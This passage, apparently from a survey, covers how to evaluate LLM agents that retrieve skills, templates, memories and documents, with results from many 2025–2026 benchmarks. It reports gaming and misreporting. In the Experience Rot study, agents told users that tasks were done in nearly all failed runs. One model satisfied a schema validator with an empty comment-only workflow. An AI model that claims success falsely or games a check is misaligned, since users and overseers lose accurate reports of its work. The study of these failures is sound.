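| Same correctness, higher cost | 142 | 169 |
| Same correctness, lower cost | 14 | 5 |
| Same correctness, similar cost | 21 | 7 |

In 169 of the wrong-skill runs, correctness stayed the same and cost rose. Of the other 30, 12 changed from right to wrong, 6 from wrong to right, 5 became cheaper and 7 stayed about the same.

The model solved 162 tasks without a skill, so the harm rate was 12/162 (7.4%) with the wrong skill and 9/162 (5.6%) with the gold skill. These rates are so close that much of the apparent harm may come from chance or from adding any skill at all. Guo and colleagues ran the 12 harmed tasks twice more with the wrong skill and twice more without it, and the harm persisted in six.

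The gold and wrong skills differed more in how often they helped. On eight tasks, the model succeeded with the gold skill but failed with the wrong skill and with no skill. For those tasks, the main disadvantage of a wrong skill was that the model did not receive the right one.

The harmful cases were also realistic retrieval errors. In eight of the 12, the wrong skill ranked first in the keyword search, so an agent that loaded only the top result would have received it. Seven of the 12 came from the 50 logic tasks, which suggests that an evaluator should look at each subject separately.

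Scoring only correctness counts the 169 costlier runs as harmless ties. The size of the added cost is uncertain because the cost measure includes response time, which varies with the load on the provider's servers. Much of the added cost also comes from reading any skill at all, since even the gold skill raised the cost of 142 tasks without changing their correctness. Checking only the final answer can also miss errors. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that two runs with equal scores may differ in their reasoning or completeness.

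Asking the model whether a skill applies may not prevent the harm. In a follow-up with 240 tasks and 12 other skills, each intended for the type of task it was used on, loading the skill turned 20 right answers into wrong ones. GPT-5.6 Terra, shown the task and the skill and asked whether to load it, chose to do so in 19 of those 20 cases. A simple rule, based on earlier runs with and without each skill, loaded it in only three. But the rule was too cautious, loading the skill in only 15 of the 33 cases where the skill corrected an answer or reduced the cost.

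### Reusing past cases

Past cases carry a greater risk of misapplication than purpose-written skills, because they are full of details from one occasion. *SWE Context Bench* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 99 programming tasks, each linked to an earlier task in the same software project. These are the shares of tasks that it resolved:

| Past material | Resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 26.26% |
| Summary of the right past case | 34.34% |
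| Summaries that the agent chose itself | 22.22% |
| Full record of the right past case | 27.27% |
| Full records that the agent chose itself | 26.26% |

When the agent chose its own summaries, it found the right case on only 36.36% of the tasks, and its success rate was 4 points lower than with no past material. This is consistent with wrong cases misleading the agent, but 4 points is only four tasks. The benchmark also reports only totals, which do not show how many of the 26 tasks solved unaided became failures, or whether the agent had picked the wrong case on those tasks. Splitting the results by whether the agent found the right case, as recommended earlier, would answer both questions.

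The same correct case helped the agent much more as a summary than as a full record. The agent may have copied mistaken steps from the full records, but the benchmark did not measure copying. The full records were also much longer, averaging about 25,600 tokens compared with 217 for the summaries. In the household-robot tests described earlier, however, small models did better with full records than with summaries. The best form for a past case probably depends on whether the agent needs its exact actions or only the cause of the problem.

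Even the right past case could be faulty, because the benchmark did not remove failed attempts from its store.

Jiang and colleagues tried to count misapplication directly. Each of their 528 sets of runs on command-line and office tasks had one run without past experience, one with cleaned-up records of past attempts, and one with a skill distilled from the same attempts. An automatic grader assigned each run to one of twelve categories. It put 10.0% of the skill runs in the category "skill guidance misapplied or ignored", compared with 0.8% of the runs without past experience.

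That category combines runs where the agent ignored good guidance with runs where it misapplied guidance. Ignoring good guidance calls for more reliance on it and misapplying guidance calls for less, so a developer cannot tell from the 10.0% which way to adjust the agent. The grader also classed 10.4% of the runs without past experience as successes guided by a skill. Those labels are wrong unless some tasks came with their own skills. A person checked the categories during development but did not check all the labels in the final comparison.

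### Stored procedures that are themselves faulty

An agent may faithfully follow the template meant for its task and still fail because the template itself is wrong. This is a particular risk when agents write their own templates. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) tested Agent Workflow Memory on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Agent Workflow Memory writes a reusable workflow after each attempt that an automatic grader marks as successful.

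When the system wrote a workflow on the shopping site, the attempt it followed had actually failed 49.5% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and 52.3% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini. On the discussion forum, the figures were 10.9% and 19.1%. The grader saw the agent's text and sometimes the final page, but none of the pages in between, so it often couldn't tell whether the agent had found the information it reported. A more capable grader with the same evidence would have the same difficulty.

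A failed attempt can still yield a good workflow if the error was in a detail that the workflow leaves out. But the results on the two sites suggest that the faulty workflows did some harm. With Gemini 3 Flash and the same ten-step limit, adding workflow memory lowered the success rate on the shopping site from 45.8% to 41.2% and raised it on the forum from 45.3% to 47.5%. The sites also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not prove that the failed attempts caused the drop.

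An agent can fail when a retrieved workflow omits a condition of the task. In one case, the task was to buy the highest-rated ceiling light within a given budget. The retrieved workflow for buying a highest-rated product was to sort the products and click on the top result, and it did not cover budgets or products with equal ratings. The agent followed it and bought the wrong light, while an agent without workflows bought the right one.

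Hajimiri and colleagues also found a carry-over error inside a stored program. Another system, which saves procedures as code, had created a function for filling in refund requests that always entered "It broke after just three days of use" as the reason, whatever the customer's complaint. Even if an agent chose this function for the right purpose and called it correctly, the old value would still appear in the output.

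Stored failures are less dangerous if whoever writes the template knows they are failures. Jiang and colleagues had a language model write skills from five past attempts at a task and tested the skills on the same task. When all five attempts had failed, the skills lowered success below the no-skill level in all six combinations of agent and benchmark, by 2 to 11 percentage points. Skills from five successful attempts raised success by 11 to 29 points, although some of that gain may have come from writing the skills with solutions to the same task in view.

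In one comparison, a skill's author worked from five attempts, three successful and two failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 74.6% of a set of command-line tasks when the skill's author knew which attempts had failed, 40.0% when the author did not, and 50.0% without a skill. This makes the shopping-site result more worrying, because the system there treated failed attempts as successes.

Templates that work at first can also get worse as an agent rewrites them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied agents that repeatedly rewrite their stored lessons as they gain experience. On simulated shopping tasks, an agent succeeded 64% of the time with workflows from eight examples but only 20% with workflows from 128, the same as with no memory. Removing one workflow that made the agent keep clicking "Next" instead of buying the product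 raised its success rate.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether memory hurt performance because the stored experience was bad or because it was rewritten badly. They used 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. A language model updated the stored lessons after each puzzle, using the correct solution. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When the model instead wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, GPT-5.4 still solved every puzzle. Since the solutions were correct, the rewriting caused the drop. Ten repeated runs on a wider set of 33 puzzles showed a smaller but more reliable drop, from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% with it.

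Rewriting often removed the conditions under which a lesson applied. Household tasks that involve moving an object to a given place are a natural near miss for tasks that also require cleaning it first. The more often the model distilled lessons from one type of task, the more those lessons interfered with the other. Similarly, memory built from a narrow set of puzzles worked on exact repetitions but failed on simple variations.

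Using the original records avoided much of this damage. In another test on the puzzles, GPT-5.4 scored 76.6% with the original records and 43.2% with lessons that a model had repeatedly rewritten. An evaluator of a store that changes over time should therefore keep the original records and dated copies of the templates. The evaluator should also repeat the near-miss test after updates, because a template that passed earlier may have lost its conditions in later versions.

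### Separating retrieval, use and storage errors

A near-miss in the agent's context is a retrieval error, because the retriever supplied the wrong item. Following the near-miss is an error of use, because the model should have noticed that it did not fit. A faulty stored template is neither, since the retriever can return the intended item and the model can carry it out exactly. Suppose the live agent received a near-miss and failed. The three controlled runs help to locate the cause:

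| No template | Right template | Near-miss | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | Fails | A retrieval error, since ignoring the near-miss would not have been enough |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Errors of both retrieval and use, since fixing either could have prevented the failure |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | The retriever supplied the wrong item, but the right template is also faulty or the model adapts it badly |
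| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | The near-miss does not reliably cause failure, so the live failure may be chance |

Each entry should be based on several runs, for the same reason that a harm rate needs a chance level. The second row applies only if the outputs contain steps from the near-miss. If they don't, the model was probably distracted rather than misled. If the agent's instructions require it to follow any template it receives, the developer should change those instructions before attributing the failure to the model.

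A faulty template and poor adaptation both appear as failures with the right template, so the three runs cannot separate them. An expert can tell them apart by carrying out the template's steps, making only the changes it calls for. If the result is wrong, the template is at fault. The evaluator can then correct the template and run the task again. If the agent succeeds, the error was in the store. If it still fails, the model is probably adapting the template badly.

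When experts have little time, the pattern of failures across tasks can show which templates they should inspect first. A faulty template should cause failures on most of the tasks where it is the right template to use, and with more than one model. The refund function would fail this check quickly, because its output would be wrong for every customer whose product had not broken after three days.

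## Detecting adaptations that break the required format

An agent can pick the right template, change the right parts and still produce something unusable. A program that receives a workflow, tool call, database query or configuration file may reject all of it over one missing quotation mark, whereas the answer to a question usually goes to a person, who can understand it even if the punctuation is wrong.

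The agent also copies the output's field names and structure from templates, so an invalid field may be the model's own mistake or may have been copied from an outdated template.

### Five checks in order

Here is a short version of the disk template in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

```json
{
  "start": "02:00",
  "source": "list_servers",
  "keep_if": {"field": "free_disk_percent", "max": 10},
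  "actions": ["open_ticket", "send_email"],
  "email_to": "server_owner"
}
```

For the certificate workflow, the agent should change the source to `list_certificates`, the field to `days_left`, the maximum to 30 and the recipient to `certificate_owner`. Each row below shows an adaptation with one mistake, and each adaptation fails a different check.

| Check | Mistake | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
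| The output parses | `"source": "list_certificates,` | The closing quotation mark is missing, so a program cannot read the file |
| It satisfies the schema | `"max": "thirty"` | The schema requires a number |
| Its fields and tools exist | `"source": "find_expiring_certs"` | The schema allows any text here, but the platform has no such tool |
| It runs | `"email_to": "server_owner"` | The name exists, but a certificate record has no server, so the lookup stops with an error |
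| It does what the user asked | `"field": "days_since_issue"` | The workflow runs but reports newly issued certificates |

If the schema lists every permitted name, the second check also covers the third. For the last check, the evaluator can load two test certificates issued a year ago, one expiring in 20 days and the other in 200. A correct workflow opens one ticket and sends one email.

The evaluator records only the first check that each output fails. An output with a missing quotation mark may also contain the wrong field, so we can't tell from these records how many outputs would be correct if the first error were fixed.

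*Chat2Workflow* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar sequence to workflows that models write for Dify, a commercial automation platform. The first stage checks that the output parses, imports into the platform, uses the requested variables and is logically consistent. The second stage runs the workflow on three test cases. Gemini 3 Pro did best of the 15 models, passing the first stage on 80.17% of the instructions and solving 60.20% of the test cases. The second figure may be too high, because when a workflow produced only a file, the benchmark checked the file's type but not its content.

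The first stage can also rank models wrongly. On software-development tasks, GLM-4.6 passed the first stage more often than GLM-4.7 (45.83% versus 41.67%) but solved far fewer test cases (5.55% versus 19.45%).

Running without an error is weak evidence of a correct result, because many online services accept invalid input without reporting an error. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, searched a commercial database of people for the seniority level "vp" and got 28,417 results. They got no results and no error when they searched for "vice_president". When they wrote a company-size range with a hyphen instead of a comma, the service ignored the range and returned 160,884 results, the same number as with no range.

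Across services from 27 companies, all 111 inputs that broke a machine-readable rule produced an error. Of 61 inputs that broke a rule stated only in the written description, 44 failed silently. Some of the researchers work for Monid, the company they used to access the services.

### Keeping invalid outputs in the score

Suppose an evaluator applies the checks to 100 outputs. The "valid but wrong" category includes outputs that crash when run or do the wrong thing.

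| Result | Outputs | Outputs left after removing these |
|---|---|---|
| Does not parse | 6 | 94 |
| Breaks the schema | 10 | 84 |
| Uses unknown names | 8 | 76 |
| Valid but wrong | 16 | 60 |
| Correct | 60 | – |

The agent succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks, a rate of 60%. Dropping the unparseable outputs raises the rate to 60/94, or 64%. Dropping the schema-invalid ones too raises it to 71%, and dropping all 24 invalid outputs raises it to 79%, although the agent has not changed. By the last method, an agent with only 40 valid outputs, 36 of them correct, would score 90% despite completing far fewer tasks.

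*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models extract facts from a text into JSON, and gives invalid outputs a score of zero for content. GPT-5.4 produced valid output 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values matched the reference exactly.

Wrenn and colleagues graded only valid workflows for meaning, reasoning that a user would discard an invalid one and try again. This is fair for judging the workflows users keep, but it complicates comparisons between their two systems. With IBM's Granite model, 31.5% of outputs were valid under the old system and 84.1% under the new one, while the share of requests satisfied fell from 27.6% to 17.2%. Multiplying the two rates gives about 9% for the old system and 14% for the new one, which reverses their order on satisfaction alone. These products are rough, because the satisfaction rates are per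 request, not per output, and there were only 29 requests.

The same study shows that a model can produce valid output without satisfying the request. Under the new system, gpt-oss-120b had the highest validity rate of all, 97.8%, but satisfied only 6.9% of requests. It often wrote a workflow containing only a single comment saying that the necessary actions were unavailable. The comment obeyed the schema, so the validator accepted it.

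### Finding the source of an invalid field

To find out whether a template caused an invalid output, the evaluator can run each task with no template, with a current template, and with the same template written for an older version of the schema. The prompt includes the current schema in all three runs. If the old version called the start time `schedule` instead of `start`, the evaluator searches the outputs for `schedule`.

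If the old field name, `schedule`, appears in 40 of 100 outputs with the old template, 3 with no template and none with the current one, the old template caused nearly all of these errors. If it appears just as often with no template, the model probably learned the old version during training. Testing with an invented name for the old field would rule out that explanation. If outputs are invalid at similar rates in all three conditions and the faults vary, the model has trouble with the format itself.

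When copying is the cause, the evaluator can tell a retrieval error from a storage error by checking whether the store held a current version of the template.

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran a close equivalent with six models and simulated calendar and task-list services. An agent completed one task and then received a similar one, on either the same version of the service or a version with one detail changed. Other agents did the second task with no earlier experience. One change renamed the field for an event's participants from `attendees` to `guests`. Another reversed a priority scale, so that 4 became the highest priority instead of 1.

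| Change | Success, no experience | Success, current experience | Success, outdated experience | Old usage copied at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed field, new name shown in the tool definition | 99% | 100% | 49% | 65% |
| Renamed field, new name only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 24% | 100% |
| Reversed priority scale | 97% | 100% | 36% | 100% |

In the first row, the agents could see the new name, but most still wrote the old one. Some noticed and corrected the mistake after reading back what the service had stored, so the failure rate is lower than the copying rate.

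These errors would not appear in a log of rejected calls, because the simulated services ignored the old field, stored an event without participants and reported the request as accepted. With complete documentation, agents told the user that the task was done in 347 of 348 failed runs. An evaluator therefore has to check every call against the current schema instead of relying on the service to reject invalid ones.

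Success also depended on the form of the stored experience. In the tests above, the earlier task was still in the conversation. In a separate set of tasks that required information from an earlier task, agents that retrieved their own notes succeeded 96% of the time when the notes were current and 76% when they were outdated. With saved scripts, the closest equivalent to a template, the rates were 91% and 61%.

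In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) found much less harm from outdated material than Xu and colleagues did. Adding examples with old field names to the tool descriptions lowered a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy by 1.3 points, and renaming fields lowered it by 0.7. Adding one similar-looking tool lowered it by 4.7. The results probably differ because the old names appeared in a description, whereas Xu and colleagues' agents could copy a successful call of their own. The evaluator should therefore test with templates or records from the agent's real store.

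Old versions are common enough to justify the test. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the release histories of 515 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard. By the latest release, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the first releases and removed 22.1%. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls the resulting problem *schema drift* and notes that agent memories rarely track versions.

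Recording the version may not be enough. When Xu and colleagues labelled agents' notes with the version of the service, the gap between current and outdated notes shrank only from 27 to 20 points. Putting the current documentation beside the notes reduced the gap to 10 points.

Feeding validation errors back to the model can also help. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues did this on two benchmarks with altered tools, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.3% on one and from 58.0% to 80.5% on the other. Running the request again without this feedback gained only one or two points. An agent with such a repair step needs separate scores for its first attempt and its final output, because the final score leaves out errors that the template caused and the repair step fixed.

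### Missing and unused components

An adaptation can also fail because it lacks a component. To find the cause, the evaluator lists the components that a correct workflow needs and looks for each one in the material that reached the model. If a component is absent from both the material and the output, the retriever probably caused the failure. If it is in the material but not in the output, the model left it out. The evaluator can test whether the retriever was at fault by adding the missing component to the material and running the task again.

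A model may invent a tool name because retrieval returned no suitable tool or because the model failed to use the right one in the list, so the invented name alone does not show whether retrieval or context use failed.

In an early study of workflow generation at the software company ServiceNow, *Reducing hallucination in structured outputs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Béchard and Marquez Ayala (2024) found both kinds of error. They trained models to turn written requests into JSON workflows. The platform had tens of thousands of possible steps, and customers could add their own. A retriever suggested the names of steps and database tables, and the model wrote the workflow. Training had taught every model the schema, so all the outputs were valid JSON in the expected form, and the remaining risk was that a model would invent step or table names.

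These results are for StarCoderBase, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 157 requests from expert users. The researchers trained one version with suggestions and one without.

| | Without retriever | With retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that did not exist | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Tables that did not exist | 20.6% | 4.2% |
| Workflow trigger exactly right | 54.7% | 66.4% |
| Overlap with the correct steps (0 to 1) | 0.669 | 0.672 |

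Retrieval removed most of the invented steps, but the overlap with the correct steps hardly changed. The model apparently replaced most of the invented steps with real steps that were also wrong, or left them out.

A second test shows why a low rate of invented names can mislead. The researchers tested the model trained with suggestions on workflows from other parts of the business, this time without suggestions. The share of invented steps rose only from 1.8% to 2.0%, because the model used steps it had memorised, but the overlap with the correct steps fell from 0.714 to 0.629. The share of invented table names rose from 6.6% to 42.8%.

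The paper gives one example of each error. In the first, the user wanted a Slack message, but the retriever did not suggest the step `send_slack_message`. The model instead used `send_notification`, which is a real step but not the one the user expected. In the second, the user asked the workflow to *try* to look up some records and to report any error. The model should have put the steps inside a `TRY` block, but it ignored the word "try".

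The second example is clearly a model error, but it may not be a case of unused material. The system left the most common steps out of the suggestions because the model was supposed to be able to use them without retrieval, and `TRY` was probably one of these. An evaluator should therefore also list the components that the model is meant to use without retrieval.

The training may have made retrieval errors more harmful. Apart from the common steps, the suggestions in the training examples always included everything the workflow needed, so training did little to teach the model that the list could be incomplete. The real retriever scored only 0.743 for finding the right steps in its top fifteen.

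Béchard and Marquez Ayala proposed searching separately for each step to make retrieval more precise. *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (2025) describes a system that first writes an outline and then gathers the data for each step. Separate searches also let the evaluator see which one failed.

### Forcing valid syntax

*Constrained decoding* prevents invalid output while the model is writing. A model writes one token at a time, and the decoder blocks every token that would break the schema. If `max` must be a number, the model cannot begin its value with a quotation mark.

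Constrained decoding works well when the model has the right content in the wrong form. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models with up to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Four broke the schema on some tasks, and constrained decoding made every output valid. On a receipt-reading task, two models had written prices as text instead of numbers. Constrained decoding raised their content scores from 0 to 1.

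The constraint could not supply missing content. Another task required a web search and an email, but the smallest model only called the search. Its output was still valid because the schema required only one tool call. A larger model made both calls, but its email body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Suppose constrained decoding makes all 24 invalid outputs in the earlier tally valid, and 9 of them are correct. The success rate rises from 60% to 69%, but the number of valid but wrong outputs also rises, from 16 to 31, and a validator can no longer catch the additional 15. An evaluator who had been excluding invalid outputs would see the score fall from 79% to 69%.

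Restricting the model to names that exist has the same drawback. As Béchard and Marquez Ayala point out, this restriction gives the model no information about which steps a workflow should include. If the Slack step is missing from the retrieved material, a model that might have invented a name must choose a real one, such as `send_notification`. That wrong step is not as easy to detect as an invented name.

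Constrained decoding prevents only some of the errors that outdated templates cause. A decoder with the current schema would stop the agent from writing `attendees`, but it would allow priority 1 after the scale was reversed, because 1 is still a permitted number. To diagnose these errors, the evaluator should therefore also run the agent without the constraint, even if the deployed system uses it.

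Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding can make content worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) asked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to schedule 200 meetings. Every output was valid, both when the prompt merely described the required JSON and when decoding was constrained. However, the share of correct outputs fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with constrained decoding. In one case, a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute one.

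Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, attribute most such losses to differences in the prompt or the output format. They prove that, if the model's reasoning stays the same and the correct answer satisfies the schema, blocking tokens cannot make that answer less likely:

P(correct, constrained) = P(correct, unconstrained) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is the model's total probability for the permitted tokens at one position in the correct answer. No Z can exceed 1, so the division never lowers the result. If the model had a 0.60 chance of writing the correct answer and the decoder blocked tokens with a total probability of 0.20 at one position, the chance becomes 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. In a test of six models with the prompt and reasoning held fixed, constrained decoding raised accuracy by about 3 to 6 points.

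Ray's result looks odd given the proof. All the outputs were valid without the constraint, so blocking invalid tokens should have changed almost nothing. Something else probably differed. For example, the prompt may have changed, or the decoder may have enforced a stricter layout than the schema required. The errors also point to a specific fault, since 102 of the 104 failures were wrong only in the meeting's duration. An evaluator can test for such differences by switching the constraint on and off with an identical prompt and checking whether outputs that were already valid change.

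The proof does not cover a schema that leaves the model no room to reason before it answers. In a smaller test with four models, Ray found 26.8% accuracy when the models had to answer directly in the schema, and 40.7% when they solved the problem first and then formatted the answer. Both studies therefore support applying the constraint only to the final output.

Another approach is to have an ordinary program do the formatting instead of the model. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the model writes a simple description of the workflow, and a program converts it to JSON. Between 99% and 100% of the results were valid JSON, and the remaining errors were missing parts and wrong values.

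Neither approach removes the need to validate the output. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six constrained-decoding tools on about 10,000 real schemas and found gaps in what they could handle.

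## Evaluating agents that choose their own searches

In most of the tests described so far, the model did not choose what the retriever searched for, so the evaluator could treat the retrieved material as given and examine how the model used it. Many current agents write their own queries, read the results and search again, which makes retrieval quality depend on both the model and the search tool. Replacing the model can therefore change r as well as a in the success identity, even if the store and the search tool stay the same.

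### Recall over a whole session

Suppose the certificate agent can run as many searches as it needs. Its first query, "certificate expiry ticket email", returns the renewal template. The agent judges this template wrong for the job and tries "nightly check open ticket email owner", which returns the disk template. A third search, for rules about emailing staff, returns the policy. The agent never searches for where the expiry dates are stored, so it never retrieves the inventory page.

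Recall at k describes a single list. For an agent like this one, the evaluator needs a measure that covers all its searches:

session recall = gold items that entered the agent's context at least once / all gold items

The score here is two out of three, with the inventory page missing. The evaluator can find out why by sending the search tool a query that an expert would write, such as "where certificate expiry dates are stored". If the page comes back, the tool could have retrieved it, but the model didn't send a suitable query. If several sensible queries miss the page, the problem is in the tool or in how the page is written.

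The same idea works for a whole test set. Running fixed queries without an agent measures the search tool, and comparing the session recall of several models that use the same tool measures their skill in using it. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues, 2026) tested the same embedding models both with the original request as the only query and with an agent that could search repeatedly before choosing and ranking the final documents. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, nDCG at 10 was on average 8.7 points higher than with the single query, though some of that gain came from the agent's ranking rather than its queries.

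Using an agent also makes differences between search tools harder to see. When Esfandiarpoor and colleagues used a weaker open model as the agent, the gap between strong and weak embedding models was 57% smaller than without an agent. An evaluator who compares two tools only through a capable agent will therefore underestimate how much they differ. Agents compensate for weak search tools, but they are much slower than a single search. On one of the two benchmarks, they took an average of 107 seconds per request, compared with 0.67 seconds.

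Session recall is hard to interpret without the number of searches, since an agent that searches for long enough will come across most of a small store. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as entering the context, because a title in a list of results is much less useful than the full document, and some harnesses delete old results when the context fills up.

### BrowseComp-Plus and the fixed corpus

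The retriever's quality can't be separated from the agent's skill if the agent searches the live web, because pages change and nobody outside the search company knows how the ranking works. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) solved this for BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions that each combine several clues. It pairs 830 of the questions with a fixed corpus of 100,195 web documents, so that anyone can change the retriever or the agent and keep everything else the same. Student annotators spent over 400 hours checking that the documents support every clue. Each question has on average 6.1 supporting documents and about 76 distractors, which the researchers found by searching the web for parts of the question.

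Each search returned five results. These are some of the scores with keyword search and with an embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B:

| Model | Accuracy, keyword | Accuracy, embedding | Session recall, keyword | Session recall, embedding | Searches per question, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 61.7% | 79.0% | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 23.0% | 50.8% | 10.2 |
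| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 16.4% | 36.9% | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 3.1% | 7.8% | 0.9 |

Within a row, only the search tool changes. The better tool raised every model's accuracy, and most models needed slightly fewer searches with it. Session recall differs even more within a column, where only the model changes. When Chen and colleagues used the whole question as a single query, keyword search put 4.7% of the supporting documents in its top 100. GPT-5 found 61.7% with the same tool in about 23 searches. Those searches returned at most 116 results, not many more than the single query did, so nearly all of the improvement came from better queries.

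Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 had almost the same accuracy with embedding search, but Opus retrieved half of the supporting documents, while GPT-4.1 retrieved little more than a third. Opus was apparently better at searching but worse at using what it found to answer questions, much like System A in the first section.

Session recall overstates what these agents read, because the tool showed only the first 512 tokens of each document. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer appeared only after that cutoff. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, although it opened fewer than two per question.

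When the researchers gave the models all the supporting documents directly, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions and Qwen3-32B answered 83.3%. Qwen3-32B could evidently use the right documents but hardly ever looked for them. Without this test, its 10.4% score when it searched for itself might have looked like poor reasoning about evidence. Some of the gap is due to the 512-token limit, and some is because a person had already worked out which documents belong together.

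The same model's retrieval quality can vary greatly with its reasoning effort. With embedding search, the open model gpt-oss-120B ran 2.2 searches per question at low effort and 18.4 at high effort. Its session recall rose from 22.5% to 52.6%, and its accuracy from 24.9% to 42.9%. Comparisons of retrievers therefore need to hold both the model and its reasoning effort fixed.

These scores date from 2025, and newer agents have almost solved the original benchmark. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, report 94.9% for GPT-5.4, with a session recall of 94.5%. They also kept the model and the search index fixed and changed only the harness, and with it the amount of text that each search returns:

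| Harness, with GPT-5.4 | Accuracy | Session recall | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.7% | 81.5% | 4.5 |
| OpenResearcher | 91.5% | 89.6% | 12.1 |
| CORE | 94.9% | 94.5% | 16.8 |

The harness is thus a third component beside the search tool and the model, although CORE also re-ranks the search results, which an evaluator could equally count as part of the tool. In a separate test with a smaller model, re-ranking and returning short extracts raised accuracy from 62.6% to 70.8%. Letting the agent reread the text around an extract, and hiding extracts it had already seen, raised it to 80.1%. The same model answered 4.6% of the questions without searching, so parametric knowledge explains very little of these scores.

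Larger corpora remain difficult. Vuong and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on six million Wikipedia articles, where it answered 51.3% of 232 similar questions. On 553 million web documents, it answered 68.4% of 57 questions, but its session recall was only 20.4%. The same facts appear many times in that corpus, and the annotators marked the duplicates as relevant, so an agent can find everything it needs and still miss most of the marked documents. For such a corpus, the evaluator should count the facts the agent has found instead of the documents, as CRUX does with its sub-questions.

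### Terminal search against embedding search

Some agents work in a terminal instead of using a retriever, so they can search the files for exact words, combine several conditions and open any part of a document. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the paper by Esfandiarpoor and colleagues) compared this method with embedding search on BrowseComp-Plus. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 69.0% of the questions with embedding search and 80.0% with a terminal, at about 70% of the cost. The terminal version also ran in a different harness, Claude Code, which may account for some of the difference.

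A test with a smaller model, GPT-5.4 nano, on 100 questions gives a more surprising result:

| Search method | Session recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 42.8% | 32% |
| Embedding search | 56.7% | 45% |
| Terminal | 28.0% | 73% |

The agent with a terminal found half as many of the gold documents as the agent with embedding search, but answered far more questions. Li and colleagues attribute this to how precisely each method selects text. The terminal agent could go directly to the relevant lines of a document and use them in its next search, whereas the retriever returned a standard extract that might not contain those lines. If the embedding version kept the benchmark's 512-token limit, a document could count as found even when the extract left out its useful part. Session recall can therefore rank two search methods in the wrong order if they show the agent different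 amounts of each document.

Among the questions that only the terminal version of Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly, the embedding version had surfaced every gold document in 59 cases, some in 83 and none in 34. Questions in this study typically had one to four gold documents, fewer than the 6.1 supporting documents per question, so the gold documents are probably only those that contain the answer. In the 59 cases, the agent may still have lacked the documents that explain the earlier clues, so its errors may not be failures to use good material.

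The advantage of terminal search shrinks as the corpus grows. When Li and colleagues doubled the corpus to 200,000 documents, accuracy with Sonnet 4.6 fell by 13.6 points and tool calls per question rose from 38.5 to 86.9. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%. Reading files directly works well once the agent is near the right document, but finding the first useful document in a large corpus takes many attempts.

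### τ-Knowledge

An agent at work usually has to find the rules, follow them and change something in a database, rather than give a short answer as in BrowseComp-Plus. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 97 customer-service tasks for an invented bank. The bank's 698 documents describe its products, its internal procedures and 51 tools that the agent can use only after finding them in the documents. A task needs 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls on average. A language model plays the customer, and the agent succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state.

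Every task has a list of gold documents. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked that each list was complete and had no unnecessary documents. They also worked through each task by hand using only those documents. The researchers ran every task four times per condition. The table shows results from March 2026, in percent except for the last column. The last two columns refer to embedding search.

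| Model | Embedding search | Terminal | Gold documents | Session recall | Searches per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 23.5 | 25.5 | 32.7 | 43 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.3 | 24.7 | 39.7 | 57 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.6 | 20.6 | 36.3 | 53 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 8.2 | 11.6 | 15.7 | 28 | 4.3 |

GPT-5.2 scored highest when the agents had to search, and Opus scored highest with the gold documents. GPT-5.2's lead with a terminal was only three of 388 runs, effectively a tie, while Opus's lead with the gold documents was 27 runs. A company that chose a model by its search score alone would not know that Opus had more to gain from better retrieval.

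Without any documents, the models solved about 2% of the tasks, which matches the two tasks that only check whether the agent invents information. The recovered share is 0.77 for GPT-5.2 and 0.60 for Opus with a terminal, and 0.71 and 0.43 with embedding search.

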